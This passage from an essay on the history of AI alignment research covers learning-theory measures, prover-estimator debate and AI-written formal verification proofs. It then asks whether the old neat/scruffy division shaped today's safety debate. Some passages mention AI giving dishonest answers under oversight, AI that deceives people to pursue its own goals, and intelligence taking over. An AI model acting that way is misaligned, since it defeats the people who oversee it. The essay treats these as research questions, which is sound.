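One candidate is the local learning coefficient, *λ*. Around the trained weights, the volume of settings whose loss is within *ε* of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ* as *ε* decreases. For a network with two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings with a loss below *ε* fill a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second weight can take any nearby value, and the settings fill a strip of width 2√*ε*, so *λ* is ½. A lower *λ* means that the task constrains the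 network's weights less.

The coefficient can show that a network has a simpler structure than its number of weights suggests, but not what that structure is. AISI's list of open problems includes whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues introduced a related measure, susceptibility, which estimates how one part of a network would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal documents or computer code. In a transformer with three million weights, attention heads that did similar jobs responded in similar ways. AISI hopes to use the measure in reverse, to find what change in the data would produce a given change in behaviour. That transformer is tiny by current standards, so this work is still a long way from forecasting how a commercial model will turn out.

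Another 2025 result concerns supervising AI on questions too hard for people to judge. In prover-estimator debate, one AI breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training on this game leads to honest answers in all but a fraction *ε* of cases. AISI takes the remaining fraction seriously. If *ε* is one in 10,000, a system that answers a million questions a day may give 100 dishonest answers daily, and in some settings a single one could be disastrous. The proof also assumes that training has settled into a stable state, and AISI asks whether theory can be used to determine when it has.

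This is more modest than what Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, and closer to the systems people build. Its researchers look for theory to explain networks that already exist, much as LeCun said theorists always do.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Dalrymple and colleagues had admitted that verifying even fairly simple software took rare skill and much labour. They hoped that AI would do most of this work, and it soon did. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Engineers had already been testing these libraries by "fuzzing", or running them on many generated inputs to see whether they crash. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО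 при помощи AI*, explains that the team turned the fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, and in the process found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had worked on the compact proofs of 2024. They had wanted short proofs then because long ones took too much computation, and had found that a short proof requires understanding. The new proofs have 33 lines per instruction, so nobody reads them. Nobody needs to, because a small program checks every step, so people can now have a proof that a program is safe without understanding why.

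Automatic proof checking partly answers an objection from 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and using it, and that no one would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. One of the researchers behind the guaranteed-safe plan, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, blamed their paper for setting computer science back by decades. With automatic checking, people no longer need to read the proof, but someone still has to read the specification.

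People who work on verification largely agree that the main difficulty is now getting the specification right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected that AI would make verification mainstream and that the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. By the following September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, wrote that the bottleneck had moved to the specification and the choice of models and assumptions. Their company sells expertise in these things, but others without that interest have reached similar conclusions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but still does not feel much confidence on hearing that someone has verified a system.

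AI can also write specifications, but not yet very well without an expert's guidance. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, complains in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* about properties that amount to "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true". This is true for any P and Q, so proving it establishes nothing about the program.

Mathematicians have found the same gap. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, treats such code as an important signal but advises some tests before relying on code written by an AI. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean proof of one famous result on the equations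 of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is the right one, because the checked proof does not depend on the paper's, but checking the Lean proof may give no support to the argument people read.

For AI safety, the hard part is stating what to prove. The team could derive its specifications from existing tests because "the program does not crash" means much the same thing for every library. Nobody has a comparable test for "the model does not deceive anyone". The libraries were also ordinary code, in which each instruction has a defined effect on a few values. In trained networks, Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors add up. The 2026 proofs do not remove that difficulty, although machines that can write very long proofs may extend what can be proved.

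Dalrymple changed course because of how fast AI was improving. He directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary commercial AI to acquire most of these abilities anyway. ARIA dropped the plan and moved the £18 million towards tools for handling proofs. The programme devoted to guarantees therefore came to depend on AI that others had built largely by experiment.

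His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new aims in May 2026. The programme had originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", like the one at the reservoir. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, and wants to use AI to make society's infrastructure harder to attack. She also expects that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme spends part of its money on ways for people to examine those. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

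## Influence or resemblance: testing the link between the two debates

Cohen's test of understanding was whether people can predict how a change to a system will alter its behaviour. The same test later appeared in Olah's work on circuits and in the plans of Nanda's team. These researchers may have inherited the idea, or they may equally have thought of it themselves, since it is a sensible test of any claim to understand a machine. The resemblance is not enough to establish influence, because similar problems tend to produce similar arguments.

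Better evidence of influence would be that the later researchers knew about the old dispute, took something from it that they were unlikely to have invented themselves, and would have acted differently without it. Few historical cases meet this standard, but one from a neighbouring field does.

### A case of real inheritance

Around 2000 a group of computer scientists set out to build the Semantic Web, a version of the World Wide Web whose pages carry labels that programs can interpret. They needed a standard language for defining the labels, so that a program told that canaries are birds and that birds have wings could conclude that canaries have wings. *Knowledge Representation in Scruffy Worlds* (Poirier, 2018) traces the design of this language, called OWL, using interviews and public archives.

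The more a language can express, the harder it is to guarantee that a program reasoning in it will ever reach an answer. Some members of the committee wanted a restricted language with that guarantee, while others wanted people to be able to combine statements freely. James Hendler, a chair of the committee, wrote to the others that Roger Schank had once used this debate to illustrate the difference between neats and scruffies. Another member suggested "Neat" and "Scruffy" as names for two versions. The committee eventually published three versions: a simple one, one restricted enough to keep the guarantee, and one without the guarantee. Many practitioners told Poirier that this choice confused the language's intended users, and they often blamed it for the slow start of the Semantic Web.

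In this case, veterans of the old argument brought it into a new project, participants used the old terms for it at the time, and it influenced a published standard. Hendler also sat on Poirier's examining committee, so Poirier was not entirely independent of her subjects, but the emails are on public record. Her earlier paper, *A Turn for the Scruffy* (2017), had called such inherited ways of thinking "thought styles".

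### The old words in new arguments

Alignment research has nothing so clear. Yudkowsky did use both labels in a November 2008 blog post, *Selling Nonapples*, where he called the roboticist Rodney Brooks "the King of Scruffy Robotics". Brooks built robots from many small modules that reacted to their surroundings without a central plan. One insect-like robot, for example, lifted its leg higher when the leg met an obstacle.

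Yudkowsky objected that "no central plan" is not a design, just as "not wood" is not a building material, and that programmers who give up one kind of order have to supply another by hand. He preferred the methods of Sebastian Thrun, who represented uncertain information as probabilities and let training fill gaps in the code. Thrun had programmed a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, and his team's car had won a 212-kilometre desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. A commenter replied that a roboticist had told him Brooks's approach worked very well and that all the top robot-soccer teams used it.

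The post also has a joke about "those evil logical Neats" who try to program everything in advance, so Yudkowsky knew the old division and put himself outside both camps. But he was writing about robots, and he had reached his position on safety by the end of 2002, so the post is poor evidence that the terms shaped his views.

People who use the labels today disagree on what they cover. DonHopkins, a contributor to a programmers' forum, counts neural networks and language models as neat, because they rely on a single formal method, and Cyc as scruffy, because it combines many. Russell and Norvig suggested in their 2021 textbook that deep learning might be a resurgence of the scruffies. Because informed people apply the labels in opposite ways, the labels are unlikely to have carried much doctrine from the earlier debate into the current one.

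### Teachers and students

One line of teaching does connect Schank to the textbook. He supervised Robert Wilensky's 1978 thesis at Yale, on understanding stories through their characters' goals. Wilensky moved to Berkeley, where he supervised Peter Norvig's 1986 thesis.

It is less clear that any attitude passed from teacher to student. In his thesis, "A Unified Theory of Inference for Text Understanding", Norvig tried to replace the separate procedures of earlier story programs with one general procedure. That was a rather neat ambition, although he was Schank's academic grandchild. Thirty years later he seemed to have moved the other way. Poirier saw him give a talk on the Semantic Web in which he showed the covers of two books, a serious textbook on knowledge representation and one about copying code from a website, and then crossed out the textbook. His reasons were practical. Elaborate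 labelling schemes had produced an error rate of 40%, while use of a much simpler one had grown more than a thousandfold in three years.

Lines of supervision like this are also easy to find. AI had few professors in the 1970s, and a professor with ten students who each supervise ten more has a hundred academic grandchildren, so some of those professors' academic descendants were likely to become important.

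Stuart Russell is a stronger case because he took part in both periods. He studied at Stanford under Michael Genesereth, who wrote a textbook of logical AI with Nilsson. In 1995 the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook included a short section headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell later founded a safety research centre at Berkeley, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He also signed the plan for guaranteed safe AI. He kept his preference for theory, although the theory changed from logic to probability and decision-making, and he brought a neat style into safety research. But he came to worry about AI by asking what would happen if the field succeeded, and a scruffy could have asked that too.

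Most founders of the safety debate came to it from outside the neat-scruffy debate. Yudkowsky had no teacher in the field. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his book with Soares, traces the book's basic argument to mailing lists, white papers and group blogs, mostly from 2005 to 2008. Olah's team modelled its work on cell biology.

### Arguments that nobody cites

McDermott asked in 1987 why logicists had to "stay indoors and practice finger exercises" while the other children played with their computers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes much the same complaint about MIRI. It is deeply sceptical that abstract work on decision theory will help, but it does not mention the earlier dispute. Soares also repeats an old demand of the neats when he argues for a science of artificial minds in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, though he does not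 use the term "neat".

Scholars who study manuscripts infer copying from shared mistakes, because two scribes may independently write the same correct word but are unlikely to make the same strange error. I know of no such error that appears in both debates.

 Any experimenter can come up with the complaint that theorists are out of touch, so its return shows very little about who read whom.

### "Cyc smell"

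The most direct attempt to connect the two periods is a comment on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. A programmer who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s, and whose early mentors included veterans of 1980s AI companies, wrote that MIRI had spent the 2010s making a classic mistake. He couldn't quite name the mistake, but he said that Cyc was the last big industrial project to make it and that MIRI's papers had the same "Cyc smell". To him, the papers seemed to treat alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution.

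He described the mistake most clearly as the assumption that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible. He thought anyone who builds a robot with a camera soon learns otherwise. In his view, the image is a large array of numbers, and the best a program can do is use calculations nobody can read to turn it into probabilities that the object in front of the camera is an apple or a can of Coke.

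Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for many years. This reader wrote that hoping for an elegant theory based on probability might also be a mistake, but a different one from Cyc's.

The programmer replied that probability stays legible only in simple cases, such as a basic spam filter, which multiplies one ratio for each word in a message:

odds of spam = starting odds × product over all words of [ P(word | spam) / P(word | not spam) ]

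Suppose spam and ordinary mail are equally common, and a message contains one word that is six times as common in spam and another that is half as common in spam. The odds that the message is spam are 1 × 6 × ½, or three to one, and anyone can see which word made spam the likelier answer. With speech or images, the tables grow and the training becomes opaque. He thanked the other reader for the correction about Cyc but still found MIRI's work of that decade a bit off.

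Both were partly right. Lenat started building without expecting a compact theory, while Yudkowsky wanted such a theory first, so they disagreed about structure and method. But they both hoped for an AI whose reasoning people could read, and the programmer distrusted that hope.

The exchange is weaker historical evidence than it looks. The programmer described himself as an outsider and had formed his impression largely from abstracts. He noticed a resemblance, whereas the reply concerned Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, which Yudkowsky knew about and rejected. Rejecting Cyc is a kind of influence, but it is the opposite of inheriting the mistake. The best-documented influence in the thread is on the programmer himself, who had learned from people who lived through the 1980s and applied their lessons to alignment. The old label came up only when a third reader asked six AI models to name the mistake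 and one, Grok, suggested the "neats" paradigm. That reader thought none of the six answers was very good.

### Were there ever two camps?

For the later debate to have inherited anything from the neat and scruffy camps, those camps must also have existed. In her 2025 study, Poirier argues that researchers used the labels not only to describe the field but also to mark out the beliefs behind an approach, come to terms with the variety of styles around them, and claim authority for some kinds of design over others.

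In her dissertation, Poirier collected comments on the dispute between neats and scruffies from the journal issue that carried McDermott's 1987 attack on logicism. Patrick Hayes, a leading neat, recalled a "bitter civil war" in which his side had used the word "logic" as a war cry, and said that it was over. Ronald Brachman thought it was still going on, and complained that conferences were turning down papers for not being formal enough.

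Yet Brachman had spent a decade making the meaning of knowledge representations more precise, so he was hardly a scruffy. Poirier (2018) points out in *Pluralizing Logics* that historians have recorded the divide well but paid little attention to people who tried to cut across it. Eugene Charniak, for example, designed a language that used both frames and predicate calculus. Hayes was proud that Schank had called him a "neat with a scruffy heart". On the OWL committee, Hayes found himself playing the scruffy, and he told Poirier that he enjoyed making his "fellow neats squirm". In the thread from Engelson and colleagues, Sloman named exceptions at both rival laboratories, including Marr, who had tried to make vision neat at MIT.

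By contrast, Cohen's 1990 survey found that only eight of 150 papers combined the two styles. The findings are compatible, because the same person can write a formal paper one year and build an untidy system the next. The labels seem to have fitted papers better than people. Both kinds of paper can appear in any field that has mathematicians and programmers, even if no community passes the styles down.

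### Explanations that need no inheritance

Different estimates of danger could produce the same split. Suppose each attempt to align a powerful AI has a one-in-five chance of success. Someone who expects to survive failures and try ten times would see an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone who expects the first failure to kill everyone would see a 20% chance, and would want a theory before starting, even if he enjoys tinkering.

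MIRI's history fits this quite well, since people who simply liked theory would have carried on with it instead of campaigning to stop AGI research. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that one of MIRI's founders announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* attributes the campaign to MIRI's belief that doom is about 99% likely.

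The problem with this explanation is that estimates of danger are linked to answers to the old questions. Yudkowsky expected sudden progress partly because he thought intelligence rested on a few deep insights, and Hanson doubted both claims. *Foom & Doom 2* also connects pessimism about alignment with long-standing disagreements over how AGI will develop. A neat view of how intelligence is structured may therefore be one cause of a high estimate of danger.

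Access to models probably matters less. In a discussion of *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, one contributor observed that training large models takes a lot of capital and good engineers. That might explain why a small institute worked on logic while OpenAI ran experiments. But the same contributor thought that people with a credible plan could find plenty of charitable money, and that experienced researchers were scarcer. Access also doesn't explain why Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in 2016 while working mainly as a theorist.

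Institutions have their own reasons to prefer one method. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a sociological history, attributes much of the rise of deep learning to benchmarking, or competition on shared tests. Companies about to release a model have reason to favour tools that will be ready in time, as Anthropic's interpretability team now does. Incentives explain this drift better than they explain why people like Leo Gao pursue complete understanding inside OpenAI.

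Abelson would have expected the resemblance anyway, since he thought every field splits this way. Sloman gave him some support by suggesting that the distinction was older than its names. He mentioned discussions in the 1950s about the difference between mathematical proofs that are easy to survey and proofs that are messy. But almost any dispute can be described as order against mess, and Abelson's idea does not predict who will take which side or when anyone will change sides.

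Donahue (2021) argues in *Android Linguistics* that AI has moved from search to stored knowledge to learning from data without resolving the questions about intelligence it began with, so they come back with each new technique. He also thinks the present dispute between neural networks and symbolic methods mixes a debate about the nature of thought with one about useful ways to build machines. The *neats vs. scruffies* entry in the Jargon File contains a similar complaint about the older dispute. People who have never heard of one another can have the same argument because the question behind it is still open. Such open questions, together with different estimates of danger, account for most of the resemblance between the two debates. Direct influence played a small part, mainly through Russell and memories of projects like Cyc.

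### Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, divided the field quite differently in November 2022. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, borrowed his labels from branches of Judaism and put himself on the Reform side. He listed eight differences:

| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers | Engineers, but also wars, politics and much else |
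| Persuading the public | Of limited value | Close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | An AI that deceives people and pursues its own goal | People using AI as a weapon, at least as much |
| Safety research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to get feedback |
| Speed of the crisis | Hours or days | Slow, with decades of warning |
| A drastic act to stop others building dangerous AI | Much discussed | Might cause the disaster |
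| Norms of mainstream science | Too slow | Worth bringing into safety work |
| Intelligence without other resources | Enough to take over | Limited without power supplies, machines and allies |

Only the row on existing systems is clearly about method, and no row is about structure. Most of the other rows concern danger and politics.

In a reply under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo described the first four descriptions of the Orthodox as lopsided but basically right and the last four as unfair. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods like six months rather than hours. On research with existing systems, he said that people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback from reality, and that this was one of the main reasons the Orthodox were pessimistic. Both sides therefore value experiments but disagree about whether present systems can provide the ones that matter.

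Readers did not fit very neatly into either side. One scored himself as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Another, on a different forum, agreed with one side on six points and the other on two. Tossing a coin for each of the eight points would produce a split of six to two or wider about 29% of the time, so scores like these are not evidence of two camps. In the discussion at *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one reader welcomed the labels for capturing long-standing divisions, while another called them purely harmful because they would encourage tribal feeling.

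### Positions the old labels misplace

Aaronson is hard to place as a neat or a scruffy. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as working on the theoretical foundations of the subject, which sounds neat, but he wanted to start from systems that already existed. In slides for a talk in May 2023, he wrote that scientific progress generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, something outside yourself that can show you are wrong. He thought alignment had had neither until very recently, and he was willing to use whichever came first.

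Soares and Christiano both favor theory, like the neats, but expect AI systems to be messy, like the scruffies. Dalrymple and colleagues look like the purest neats because they want theorems, but their plan allows the AI itself to remain a black box. Cammarata works by experiment, like a scruffy, but reports that neurons are tidy.

The labels have no place at all for the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares now call for.
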